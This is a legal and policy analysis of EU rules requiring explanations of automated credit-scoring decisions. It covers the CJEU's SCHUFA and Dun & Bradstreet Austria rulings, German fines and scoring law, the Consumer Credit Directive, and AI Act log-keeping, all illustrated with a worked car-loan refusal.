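The right to this information applies at least to the decisions described in Article 22. That article generally forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows them if they are necessary for a contract with her, if a law authorises them or if she has explicitly consented. Where the controller relies on a contract or consent, she can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a human to step in.

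A lender that buys its scores may be unable to explain them. In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods but, citing trade secrecy, would not disclose the factors or their weights. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions. On that view, SCHUFA owed her no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

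The CJEU closed this gap on 7 December 2023 by holding that a bureau makes an automated decision when it produces a score, if a third party "draws strongly" on that score in entering into, carrying out or ending a contract with the person. The bureau then has to explain the score.

The Court set no percentage for "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, banks refused almost every applicant whose score was too low. A lender that automatically refuses everyone below a bureau score of 600 clearly meets the test, but one whose own scorecard gives up to 530 points, at most 20 of them from the bureau's score, probably doesn't. In the worked application from the earlier sections, the lender's software refused the loan and no employee intervened, so the lender itself would owe the explanation.

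### A refusal over €10 a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified in the court papers as CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria (D&B), then called Bisnode Austria.

CK complained to Austria's data protection authority, which ordered D&B to explain the logic of the assessment. D&B went to court and argued that it did not have to tell her anything more because of a trade secret. According to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Federal Administrative Court found in October 2019 that D&B had infringed her right of access. D&B had told her little about the calculation except that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

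D&B's information included a score and showed that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her a €10 contract because of her rating. Vienna's administrative court, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien (2022), thought it highly likely that the information was untrue.

The 2019 decision was final, but D&B sent CK nothing more. She asked the City of Vienna to enforce it, and in January 2020 the city refused because it considered the information she already had sufficient. She challenged the refusal before the Verwaltungsgericht Wien. Under Austrian law, an enforcement order must specify exactly what the company has to do, so the judge had to work out what a meaningful explanation would contain, and appointed a university professor as an expert.

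### What the expert wanted D&B to disclose

The expert's list had five main items. The middle column shows what each would mean for the car-loan applicant.

| What the expert wanted | Equivalent in the worked application | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Her data behind each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex | 85% utilisation, 3 years of history, $62,000 joint income, no missed payments | few, unless the data also concern someone else |
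| The mathematical formula | 300 points plus the points for four characteristics | trade secret |
| The value she received for each factor | 40, 50, 120 and 100 points | trade secret, but also information about her |
| The intervals within which everyone receives the same value | the range of utilisation that earns 40 points | trade secret |
| Scores from six months before to six months after hers, calculated by the same rule | other applicants' scores from September 2025 to September 2026 | other people's privacy |

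The intervals would have revealed more than is apparent from the table. For each factor, the expert wanted the lowest and highest possible values and the points at which CK's own value would have gone up or down. To prove these extracts correct, D&B would also have had to describe the complete tables. For the car loan, that would mean disclosing the whole scorecard, which a competitor could copy.

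The list of other people's scores was meant to test whether D&B had described its real method. A checker could put those people's data into the formula and see whether it produced the scores D&B had issued. The expert wanted D&B to document at least 100 cases in full, or to let the court pick a smaller number, but no fewer than 25.

If a company describes a formula that gives the wrong score for one person in ten, the chance that 25 randomly chosen cases include at least one mismatch is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%. If the formula is wrong for only one person in a hundred, the chance is 22% with 25 cases and 63% with 100. Checking 25 cases would therefore expose a largely invented method but could easily miss a rule that affects few people.

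D&B would also have had to state who had commissioned each score, and when and to whom it had supplied it. Otherwise it could have invented 100 scores that fitted the formula. It would have had to give detailed reasons for any score that did not fit and, if the comparison raised doubts about the formula, give an expert access to its systems. But the details that made the list hard to fake also made it intrusive, because CK would have received the financial assessments of people who had nothing to do with her dispute.

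### What the Court decided CK was owed

On 27 February 2025, the CJEU held that CK could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The explanation must be concise, intelligible and easily accessible. Its main purpose is to let her give her view on the decision and contest it, which she can't do effectively without understanding why the software rated her as it did.

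Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. But a company can't use its model's complexity as a reason not to explain it. The person must at least be able to understand which of her data the software used. The Court suggested that the Vienna judge could accept a statement of how far a change in CK's data would have led to a different result, known as a counterfactual explanation.

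The Court treated errors in the data separately. CK could check her data for errors under the general right of access. If D&B had shown her a different credit profile from the one the operator relied on, the same right covered the operator's version. D&B would then also have to explain how it had reached the real result and why that result differed from the "equal weighting" result.

Under the ruling, companies may disclose a formula, provided that they explain it. Advocate General Richard de la Tour (2024), advising the Court in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, would have excluded algorithms from what a person can demand because they are too technical for most people. That reasoning fits a machine-learning model with hundreds of inputs better than a scorecard with four. The car-loan applicant could easily add up her own points, so a lender that wanted to withhold them would have to argue that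 they are secret rather than too technical.

### How to weigh secrets and other people's data

A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests in each case and decides how much of the material the applicant may see. As in the Pankki S case, protecting other people's rights can't mean that the applicant receives no information at all.

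Austria had a rule that generally denied access if it would endanger a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR bars such a rule, because a member state cannot decide in advance how the right of access weighs against secrecy. D&B therefore could not refuse access merely by showing that its algorithm was secret.

The court did not say when a company must hand over the material. Read literally, the judgment could require a lender to send a file to the authority whenever an applicant asks for an explanation and the lender wants to withhold part of it. A lender with thousands of such requests a month would overwhelm the authority. It seems more workable for the lender to tell the applicant that it has withheld something, and to submit the material if she complains or sues.

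The Court also did not weigh the expert's five items itself. In the worked application, the applicant has a strong claim to her own four point values because they concern her directly and reveal only four cells of the scorecard. Her claim to the complete tables is weaker, since she can contest the decision without knowing how many points other attributes would receive. The other applicants' files should probably be disclosed only to the authority or court, which can check them and tell her whether the scores matched.

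The authority or court can also reject the claim of secrecy. A lender might call its list of factors a trade secret, but most people in the industry know that lenders consider missed payments and card debt. The exact points each factor receives are more plausibly secret, because a competitor would have to collect years of repayment data to work them out.

### An explanation of the worked application

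If the car-loan applicant lived in the EU, her lender could answer her request like this:

> You asked how we decided application no. 1047 for a car loan. Our software refused it on 3 March 2026, and no employee reviewed the decision. Your application said that you and your co-applicant earned $62,000 a year together. A credit report that we obtained from (bureau's name) on 2 March 2026 showed that you were using 85% of your card limit ($8,500 of $10,000), had had credit for three years, and had missed no payments. The software gives points for each of these facts, based on how well past borrowers with similar records repaid their loans, and adds them up. You had 610 points, which was too few for approval. You lost the most points for high card use, followed by your short credit history and then your income. You lost none for missed payments. If you had been using less than half of your card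 limit and everything else had been the same, we would have approved the loan. You can tell us if any of these facts is wrong, give us your view, ask an employee to review the decision, and contest it.

This is much more useful than the American notice for the same refusal, which named three factors without any figures. If the lender used the wrong card limit, as in the earlier example, she can see the mistake in the letter. She can also work out that she was using less than half of her real limit and that the lender should have approved the loan.

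The letter doesn't disclose the cut-off of 640, the points for each fact or the bands of the scorecard, apart from the boundary at half the card limit. It gives the joint income, from which the applicant could work out her partner's salary, but they applied together and she probably knows it already.

A cautious lender might add to the letter that card use can change the total by up to 150 points and missed payments by up to 100. The letter only ranks the criteria, whereas Richard de la Tour thought an explanation should describe both the criteria and their weighting. The Court did not repeat this requirement, but the lender could meet it this way without publishing the scorecard.

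The sentence about card use would probably not be enough by itself. It does not tell the applicant that the software also considered her income, and the Court required that she be able to understand which data the software used. She could then miss an error in the income figure, even though full points for income would also have got her the loan.

A counterfactual can, however, identify a factor that a ranking misses. In the hypothetical model described by Shanklin and colleagues, the ranked reasons omitted high card use. It could still be true of such a model that lower card use would have changed the result, and telling the applicant this would show her which figure to check.

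### Whether the applicant can check the explanation

The ruling's most serious weakness is that an applicant may be unable to tell a true explanation from a false one. Suppose the car-loan applicant earned 645 points, but the software deducted 35 because of her postcode and the lender left the deduction out of its letter. The rest of the letter could still be accurate, because she would have 610 points and lower card use would have got her the loan. She would never learn that without the deduction she would have been approved even with her existing card use.

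A copy of her data would not reveal that the lender had left her postcode out of its explanation. The copy would include the postcode, but the lender needs that to write to her, so its presence doesn't show that the software used it. She could test the explanation by paying off part of her card and applying again, but by then her history would be longer and the lender might have a new scorecard. Disclosing her points would help a little, because they would have to add up to 610. But a lender willing to omit the postcode could also adjust another figure.

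CK had an unusually strong reason to doubt what D&B told her, because a very good rating was hard to reconcile with being refused a contract for €10 a month. If D&B had told her that her rating was mediocre, she might have believed it.

The Vienna court argued that the right of access would be useless if companies could give wrong information without anyone noticing. Richard de la Tour agreed that CK had to be able to verify the explanation by checking for an "objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the method and the result. The CJEU did not adopt this test. It required the company to explain what it "actually applied", so a false explanation breaks the law, but the CJEU did not require the company to give the applicant the means to prove the explanation false.

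There are good reasons not to give every applicant those means. The expert's method needed the formula and at least 25 other people's files, and few applicants could have used them without help. Richard de la Tour suggested that anonymised examples of similar cases might help a person understand her own case. Such examples would be much less useful for detecting a lie, because nobody could ask the people who were scored whether the scores were real.

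An authority or court can run the expert's test without showing the applicant any of these files. Under the GDPR, the authority can demand all the information it needs, and its staff have a duty of secrecy. In the postcode example, it could take the inputs and model version from the decision log, run the application through scorecard 4.2 and find that the factors in the letter did not produce 610 points. It could then check a sample of other cases to see whether the lender had omitted the postcode from those letters too.

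This is better than sending other people's files to applicants, but applicants must still rely on the authority, as the customer did in Pankki S. The CJEU allows the authority to see the disputed material but does not require it to test a sample or rerun the model. An authority that only checks that the letter is intelligible would miss the postcode.

The check also depends on old records. More than five years passed between the final Austrian decision in CK's favour and the CJEU's ruling. D&B could explain the procedure "actually applied" to her only if it still knew which data and model version it had used. Even a complete log is unreliable if the company has altered it, though cryptographic checks can reduce this risk.

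### What happened next in Austria

After the CJEU's ruling, the Verwaltungsgericht Wien had to decide what D&B must tell CK. The ruling also mattered for other complaints. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht, Austria's Federal Administrative Court, had paused a similar credit-scoring case to wait for it.

Within two weeks of the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers. It warned that a general description of a scoring method would probably not be enough and that explanations had to address the individual case. Companies that claimed secrecy had to give the authority the material where necessary. The authority said it would apply the ruling immediately and that companies that did not comply could face fines.

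Some companies denied that they made automated decisions. In a case reported in PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions*, a credit agency had told a person that it made none, but the court ruled that calculating a score counts as an automated decision when third parties rely substantially on it for their contracts.

Austria's Supreme Administrative Court has since made explanations harder to get. In June 2026 it ruled on a man's request for a credit bureau to explain the logic behind his score, which a mail-order company had looked up in April 2019 (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2026). The data protection authority had ordered the bureau to explain it, and a lower court dismissed the bureau's challenge. The lower court considered it enough that the company could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if a score was too low. The Supreme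 Administrative Court overturned this judgment because the lower court had not established that the company had actually made any such decision about him.

This is a defensible reading of the GDPR, since Article 15(1)(h) refers to the automated decisions in Article 22. But the article grants the information "at least in those cases", which leaves room for a broader duty. The Austrian reading also creates a problem of proof. The bureau's records show that the company requested a score, but only the company's decision log shows how it used the score. A customer who saw fewer payment options at the checkout may not realise that software made a decision about him.

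According to *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), from the German court LG Bayreuth, courts should presume that a score strongly influences a business's decisions if the business pays for the bureau's services, unless someone proves otherwise. Another German court, OLG München, was stricter. In *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring* (2025), it rejected a claim to stop automated scoring because the claimant had not shown a decision that rested mainly on the score. The presumption seems fairer in access cases, because the bureau can ask its client what happened much more easily than the customer can.

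It is also uncertain whether losing a payment option affects customers significantly enough for the rules on automated decisions to apply. Austria's Supreme Court for civil cases, the Oberster Gerichtshof, put this question to the CJEU in August 2025 (*Verzoek om een prejudiciële beslissing*, 2025). A consumer association had sued Universal Versand, a mail-order company that rates customers red, yellow or green. Customers rated red can't pay by invoice or instalments but can still order by credit card or PayPal. An employee reviews those rated yellow. The court leaned towards the view that losing the option does not significantly affect customers who have other reasonable ways to pay. That view is less convincing for customers who need instalments because they can't afford to pay at once.

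The judges also asked when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. A lower court had accepted that Universal could not practically have employees check every customer, because it receives 50,000 to 60,000 orders a month, about 90% of them paid by invoice or instalments. Making roughly 50,000 checks at five minutes each would take about 26 full-time employees, which would be expensive but perhaps not impossible for a company whose average order is €650. Hiring more staff would not as easily solve the other problem the lower court raised, that online customers expect an immediate answer.

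### The Commission's proposed changes

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to settle this last question in favour of companies by allowing an automated decision that is necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law meant to cut businesses' compliance costs (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). The change would make it easier for a lender to justify refusing applicants automatically. Because it concerns when lenders may automate a decision, it would not by itself reduce what they must explain afterwards.

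The Commission's draft could also affect the explanations themselves, because it would let a controller refuse an access request, or charge a fee for it, if the person abuses the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The car-loan applicant should be safe if she wants to check whether the lender used the correct card limit, but less certain of access if she mainly wants evidence for a discrimination claim. Under current law, the context of her request makes no difference, as the Pankki S ruling confirmed.

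Trade unions have a similar concern about employees. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which found that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work. A lender might similarly argue that a borrower was using data protection law to fight about money. The two purposes often overlap, because someone who suspects her data was used unlawfully needs to see it before she can sue.

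The proposal is not yet law. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the position maintained high standards of privacy (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026). Rudl disagrees, arguing that it would make data easier to use, often at the expense of data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

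The Council still has to agree a text with the European Parliament. In a December 2025 newsletter, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025) expected the negotiations to take at least two to three years, because the proposal went well beyond technical changes. Until the new rules apply, lenders must follow the CJEU's two rulings.

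## Credit refusals in Germany: fines for missing reasons and the new SCHUFA score

German data protection authorities have fined two financial companies for not properly explaining why their software rejected credit card applications. In March 2026 SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau, introduced a score that consumers can add up themselves. Since 20 November 2026, most people who apply for consumer credit in Germany can demand an explanation from the lender if software helped assess them.

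### The fines in Berlin and Hamburg

In the Berlin case, a bank's software rejected a customer's application for a credit card. When the customer asked why, the bank refused to give comprehensible reasons. The city's data protection authority (BlnBDI) fined the bank €300,000, more than half of the €549,410 in fines it imposed on private organisations in 2023 (BlnBDI, 2024).

Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, names the bank and dates the fine to 31 May 2023. It cites the duty to process data transparently, the right to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and the duty to protect a person's ability to contest such a decision. The fine came before both of the CJEU's rulings on credit scores, but the authority did not need them because the bank had made the decision itself.

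In the Hamburg case, a financial company's software rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit standing. When they asked for reasons, the company's answers did not meet its duties to inform them. The company was fined €492,000, according to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), a statement by Hamburg's authority. The fine would have been higher if the company had not cooperated extensively and worked hard to improve how it handles such requests. The company accepted the fine.

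The authorities objected to the missing explanations, not to the refusals themselves. Thomas Fuchs, who heads the Hamburg authority, said that a company that uses software to make decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons to them in a way they understand. Both fines were far below the GDPR's maximum of €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

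The Hamburg customers, like CK in the Austrian case, had reason to be suspicious of their refusals. Applicants with worse credit may never complain, so the authorities probably hear about only some of the bad explanations. A fine also doesn't get the applicant the card or even the reasons for the refusal.

### How the new SCHUFA score works

SCHUFA stores data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in Germany, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a report by vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations. SCHUFA launched its new score on 17 March 2026, according to *SCHUFA Group revenue grows again in 2025* by BIIA, a trade association for business information companies.

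The score runs from 100 to 999 points, and a higher score means better creditworthiness. It is the sum of the points for twelve criteria, which SCHUFA chose from 250 possible ones, BIIA reports. They include payment defaults, the age of the oldest bank account and credit card, the time spent at the current address, recent inquiries about financial products, and current loans. Having no payment defaults can earn a person up to 264 points, according to Expatica, a website for people living abroad.

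| | Earlier scores | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | percentage, up to 100 | 100 to 999 points |
| What consumers usually saw or see | a general "base score" | the same score as companies |
| What companies saw or see | one of six scores for different industries, such as banks or telecommunications | the same score as consumers |
| Can consumers recalculate it? | no | yes |

Consumers can look up their points in a free SCHUFA account or through its partner bonify. SCHUFA also offers a tool that explains the score, which it calls the first completely transparent one in the world. By 20 April, more than 900,000 new users had registered for the account or bonify, a small share of the 68 million people. A survey described in *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) found that most Germans had never looked up their score.

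Consumers who check their new SCHUFA score may see a number that their bank doesn't use. SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* reported that about 25% of its industry-score customers had switched to the new score, and expected about 50% to have done so by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and get its approval before switching, so SCHUFA has given companies until the end of 2028. Until then, consumers who check all their points may still not know which score led to a refusal.

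### What visible points reveal

The best argument for showing people the points is that they can find mistakes. Suppose a woman has lived in the same flat for twelve years, but SCHUFA has recorded only two. If two years earn 30 points and twelve years earn 80, the mistake lowers her score from 690 to 640. She can see from the points which entry to dispute, whereas a single percentage would have let her see only that her score was worse than she expected.

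Vzbv describes consumers who had trouble getting their entries corrected. One wanted SCHUFA to correct the recorded age of his address. SCHUFA would do so only if he paid for and sent an official certificate of registration, and it did not tell him where the data had come from. Another wrote to SCHUFA in early April for information and a correction, and had no answer by early May. Several people asked why their rating had dropped and received only general explanations of the method.

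These complaints come from especially striking cases at consumer advice centres between March and May 2026, so they can't show how common such problems are. Some are about the criteria rather than errors. A man with more than €300,000 in liquid assets and no debts objected to his score of 695, but none of the criteria listed above measures savings. He can see from the points why his score is so low and still think it is unfair.

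People can also use the points to raise their scores without becoming more likely to repay. They might keep an old credit card they don't need, or stay with an expensive bank because opening a new account could lower their score. Vzbv reports that some consumers already feel forced to behave like this. Gaming is less of a worry with some other criteria, such as having no defaults. That criterion is worth 264 points, more than a quarter of the maximum score, and people usually earn them by paying on time.

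SCHUFA's decision also weakens the claim that a scoring company can't survive if it shows people how its score works. According to *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026), consumers can now calculate the score themselves, which is close to what the court's expert wanted from Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A rival could copy SCHUFA's points system but would still lack its data on 68 million people. A lender that discloses its own scorecard may lose more, because its competitors can buy the same bureau data.

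The most serious limitation is that the points explain SCHUFA's score, not the lender's decision. An applicant with 695 points might pass at a bank with a cut-off of 650, fail at one with a cut-off of 720, and fail at a third because of her income. Her SCHUFA account would not show which of these had happened. Vzbv has asked lawmakers how consumers can find out what effect a score had on their application for a loan or a phone contract.

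### What applicants say they want to know

A British survey suggests that people care about the lender's own reasons at least as much as the technology. Lui, Lamb and Durodola (2025), in *A right to explanation for algorithmic credit decisions in the UK*, received answers from 62 members of the public and, in a separate questionnaire, from 37 bank employees. All but one of the 62 thought that customers were entitled to an explanation if a bank refused them a loan. The members of the public chose these items for it:

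| What the explanation should include | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Full list of the criteria used | 83.3% |
| The bank's concerns about the application | 81.7% |
| Who decided the application | 53.3% |
| The role that AI played | 43.3% |
| Information about the individual who decided | 31.7% |

Most wanted the explanation by email (88.1%), and about half wanted a phone call from a person (49.2%). Only 6.8% wanted the explanation from a chatbot.

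Bank employees were nearly as supportive. Thirty-two of the 37 favoured a mandatory right to an explanation after an automated refusal, and 19 thought this right should take priority over the bank's trade secrets. However, they ranked a list of the bank's concerns last among the possible contents of an explanation, while the public ranked it a close second.

The sample is small and probably not representative. Lui and colleagues recruited members of the public by email and social media, which tends to attract people who already care about the subject. They approached seven banks, but only employees of Barclays and HSBC took part. They combine the two groups to get 99 people, just short of the 100 they regard as a sensible minimum, even though the groups answered different questionnaires. Since 61 out of 62 people favoured explanations, a larger survey would very likely still find a majority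 in favour, but the order of the items is less certain.

The participants also saw no actual explanations, so their answers can't show which kind would help them find an error or get a loan next time. Lui and colleagues recommend that banks disclose the weights of their criteria, but the percentages they report concern only the criteria themselves.

### What Article 18 requires of lenders

Article 18 of the European Union's revised Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), lets borrowers ask for the lender's reasons whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". Member states had to pass the necessary laws by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023).

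A lender could try to avoid the GDPR's rules on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve each refusal. That would make no difference under Article 18, because of the word "involves". The lender itself also owes the applicant the explanation, so she no longer has to show that it drew strongly on a bureau's score, which was the issue in the 2023 SCHUFA judgment.

Under the directive, an applicant can ask for "human intervention". The lender must then clearly explain the assessment to her, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and have the lender review both the assessment and the decision.

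If the lender refuses the loan, it must tell her without delay. It must also tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to human assessment and how she can contest the decision. But Article 18 doesn't require the notice to contain the reasons. Unlike an American applicant, she may have to infer from a description of her rights that she can ask for the reasons.

The review could be a formality, since the directive does not specify what the reviewer must check. In the worked application, an employee who ran the same inputs through the same scorecard would get 610 points again. She would notice the wrong card limit only if she compared it with another document, such as a card statement. Article 18 gives the applicant an argument for such a check, because it requires lenders to use accurate information and verify it where necessary. It also requires them to document and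 keep this information, but sets no retention period.

For joint applications, the lender has to assess the applicants' joint ability to repay. The partner's income is therefore part of the assessment the lender must explain, and his privacy would be a weak reason to leave it out of the letter.

### How Germany wrote Article 18 into law

Germany missed the deadline for passing its law by about six months but had it ready in time for November 2026. Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung der Richtlinie (EU) 2023/2225 über Verbraucherkreditverträge* (2026), the text in the official gazette, puts most of the new rights in the Federal Data Protection Act. A woman whom a German lender refuses a car loan can now get the following:

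| What she gets | From whom | Does she have to ask? |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that the lender used automated processing, and how to contest the refusal | lender | no |
| The bureau's information, details of its database and the categories of data used, if these led to the refusal | lender | no |
| Explanation of the assessment and of how the software affected the decision | lender | yes |
| Review of the assessment and the decision | lender | yes |
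| Her data, the criteria, the most influential weights, what her score means and who received it | whoever calculated the score | yes |

The second row resembles the American notice about credit reports but should reveal more, because the German lender has to pass on the information it received. If the bureau wrongly reported a missed payment, the applicant could see the error at once without having to order her file.

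A lender that fails to send these notices, or sends incomplete ones, commits an offence under the Act, but failing to give the explanation itself is not a listed offence. That gap may matter less than it seems, because consumer associations can also go to court over breaches of these rules, and authorities can still impose GDPR fines like those in Berlin and Hamburg if the decision was fully automated.

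Some refusals remain outside the new rules. The law exempts cards whose holders must repay the balance within 40 days, without interest and for only a small fee. Applicants for such a card would still have to rely on the GDPR, as the applicants in the two fine cases did. The same is probably true of someone like CK, who was refused a phone contract rather than a loan. But purchases on invoice can count as credit. A large online shop that lets customers pay later without interest is exempt only if it gives them no more than 14 days and no third party provides the credit.

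### The new scoring rules

The last row of the table comes from section 37a, which replaces Germany's previous rules on scoring. It authorises automated decisions based on scores, as the GDPR allows national law to do, but sets conditions. The person scored can contest such a decision and have a human make it instead.

The section covers lenders' own scorecards as well as bureau scores. It requires disclosure of the most influential weights, which goes further than the CJEU's ruling in CK's case. Whoever calculates the score normally has one month to answer.

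Scores may not use a person's age, sex, name, address data, social media data, payments into and out of bank accounts, or sensitive data such as health information. A lender could apparently score the income shown on an applicant's payslips but not the same income shown on her bank statement. It is unclear whether the ban on using age helps the 22-year-old who complained to a consumer advice centre about losing points for his short financial history. The age of a person's oldest credit card is a different measure from the person's own age, but the two are linked, since few 22-year-olds have had a card for 15 years.

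It is also unclear whether the ban on address data covers how long a person has lived at an address, one of SCHUFA's criteria at the launch. Lawmakers may have been thinking mainly of lenders that mark people down for living in a poor neighbourhood, and the time spent at an address does not indicate what the neighbourhood is like. But the text bans "address data" without qualification, and a court could reasonably read that to include the date someone moved in.

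Industry groups opposed parts of the law before it passed. Bitkom (2026), an association of digital companies, supported the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft failed to provide it, and objected to a blanket ban on address data. According to Lobbyregister's *Änderungen des §37a BDSG für mehr Rechtssicherheit* (2024), the credit bureau CRIF had argued that parts of an earlier draft violated EU law. If a court agreed with CRIF about the final version, bureaus might lose the law's authorisation as well as its restrictions.

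Whoever calculates a score must keep for one year the information needed to explain it. An American lender must keep a refused consumer application for 25 months, and CK's dispute lasted more than five years. If a bureau calculates a score on 1 December 2026 and deletes the information a year later, an applicant who first suspects a mistake in February 2028 could still ask her lender, which must keep the information it used in its own assessment. But the lender may have only the bureau's total, without the points that make it up.

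## Log-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require lenders and their software suppliers to keep the logs of credit-scoring systems for at least six months, half the period required by the German rule on scores. An amendment in July 2026 postponed this duty by 16 months, to 2 December 2027. The Act doesn't list what a credit-scoring log must contain, and it gives applicants no right to see one.

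### Which lending systems are high-risk

The Act's logging rules apply to high-risk AI systems, which include systems intended to evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores (Annex III, point 5(b)). According to the Act's recitals, such systems can determine whether a person gets money, housing or a phone line, and can repeat past discrimination.

Point 5(b) does not cover systems that score only companies. It also excludes systems that detect financial fraud, as Wendehorst and Dorffner (2025) note in *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO*, a legal opinion for Austria's social affairs ministry. If fraud software mistakes an applicant's payslip for a forgery, the Act may not require a log of the mistake, even though the mistake, like a low score, can lead the lender to refuse her loan.

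The Act exempts some Annex III systems that perform only minor tasks, such as preparing material for a human assessment. But the exemption doesn't cover systems used for profiling, according to the law firm Paul Weiss (2026). Credit scoring is profiling because it evaluates a person's finances from their data, so a lender can't claim the exemption by describing the score as preparation for an employee's decision.

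The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat software that ranks job applicants as high-risk even if recruiters can override it, because recruiters rely heavily on its scores. The law firm William Fry reports that a credit-scoring system is high-risk whatever else it does. A lender therefore couldn't avoid the rules by building its scorecard into a general customer-service program.

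The Commission's draft guidelines, published on 19 May 2026, also cover systems that carry out several steps. If one program reads payslips, fetches the credit report and runs the scorecard, the Commission would assess it as a whole, according to Paul Weiss. A separate tool that only converts payslips into text might be exempt.

A lender could argue that the Act does not cover a simple scorecard, because the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to produce an output, and a fixed table of points infers nothing. The argument is weaker if a developer derived the points by regression from data on past borrowers, as is usual, and it hardly applies to a machine-learning model. A lender that relies on it would be taking a risk to avoid keeping records that it mostly needs anyway.

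### When a bank is provider, deployer or both

The provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses it. One bank can be both:

| Arrangement | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Bank develops a scorecard for its own use | bank | bank |
| Bank uses a software company's scorecard under the company's name | software company | bank |
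| Bank puts its own name on the company's scorecard | probably bank | bank |
| Bank buys finished scores from a credit bureau that built its own model | bureau | bureau, and perhaps the bank |

In the third case the bank takes on the provider's duties for a model it didn't build. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the July amendment, specifies what the original supplier must then give the bank, including technical documentation, known limitations and ways the model fails, and technical access for testing. The amendment would give a bank whose supplier would share only a validation report a better claim to the rest.

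The fourth case is uncertain because the bank uses the bureau's score but doesn't operate the bureau's system. If the bank feeds the score into its own scorecard, it is at least the deployer of that scorecard. Paul Weiss reports that the Commission planned separate guidelines on how responsibility is divided between such companies.

### What the logs are for

Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives three purposes for the records:

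- to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, or in which someone has substantially modified it
- to help the provider monitor the system after its release
- to help the deployer monitor how it operates

All three purposes concern the system rather than any one applicant, so a log could serve them well and still not show an applicant why she was refused. For instance, the lender could record that scorecard 4.2 refused 38% of applicants in March, up from 31% in February. That might lead an analyst to a fault in the bureau's data, but it wouldn't tell the applicant that her own card limit was wrong in that data.

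Article 12(3) lists minimum log fields only for certain biometric systems, such as those that search for a face in a database. Their logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. The Act has no such list for credit scoring, and it is odd that it doesn't require even the model version behind a refused loan. The biometric list is still a useful starting point for lenders, because time, data source, input and human reviewer also matter in lending.

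Article 13 requires the provider to tell deployers how to collect, store and interpret the logs, where relevant. datenschutz notizen, a German data protection blog, compares this to handing over the keys. For example, a scorecard might record "limit source: 2" when it has used the highest past balance in place of a missing card limit. Unless the instructions explain the code, the lender's staff might not be able to tell from the entry why the car-loan applicant's utilisation was 85%.

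### A field list for credit scoring

Suppose the car lender replaces its scorecard in January 2028, after the rules have started to apply, and the same applicant applies on 3 March 2028 with the same data. The lender could defend a log with these fields:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Application number and time | no. 2210, 3 March 2028, 10:42 | find every application affected by a fault |
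| Model and policy versions | scorecard 6.0, policy 15 | see whether a change to the system changed its results |
| Inputs, with source and date | $8,500 of $10,000, bureau report of 2 March | detect wrong data; let the provider check whether applicants now differ from those it built the model on |
| Missing or replaced values | no limit reported, highest balance used | detect errors that the input alone would hide |
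| Score, cut-off and result | 610, 640, refused | monitor scores and refusal rates |
| Human review | none | check whether employees really review decisions |
| Errors and warnings | bureau replied at second attempt | identify technical risks |
| Reasons and ranking method | utilisation, history, income; points below maximum | explain the refusal under data protection and consumer credit law |

At least one of Article 12's purposes clearly supports each row except the last. The lender should still record the information in that row, because it may otherwise be unable to reproduce the reasons it gave, but it should state the correct purpose for doing so.

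The row on human review matters most when employees confirm the software's proposals. As datenschutz notizen points out, a log that shows who reviewed a decision and when can help distinguish real oversight from automatic approval. If an employee confirmed 200 refusals in ten minutes, an average of three seconds each, the lender could conclude that she had not reviewed them, even if its policy required her to.

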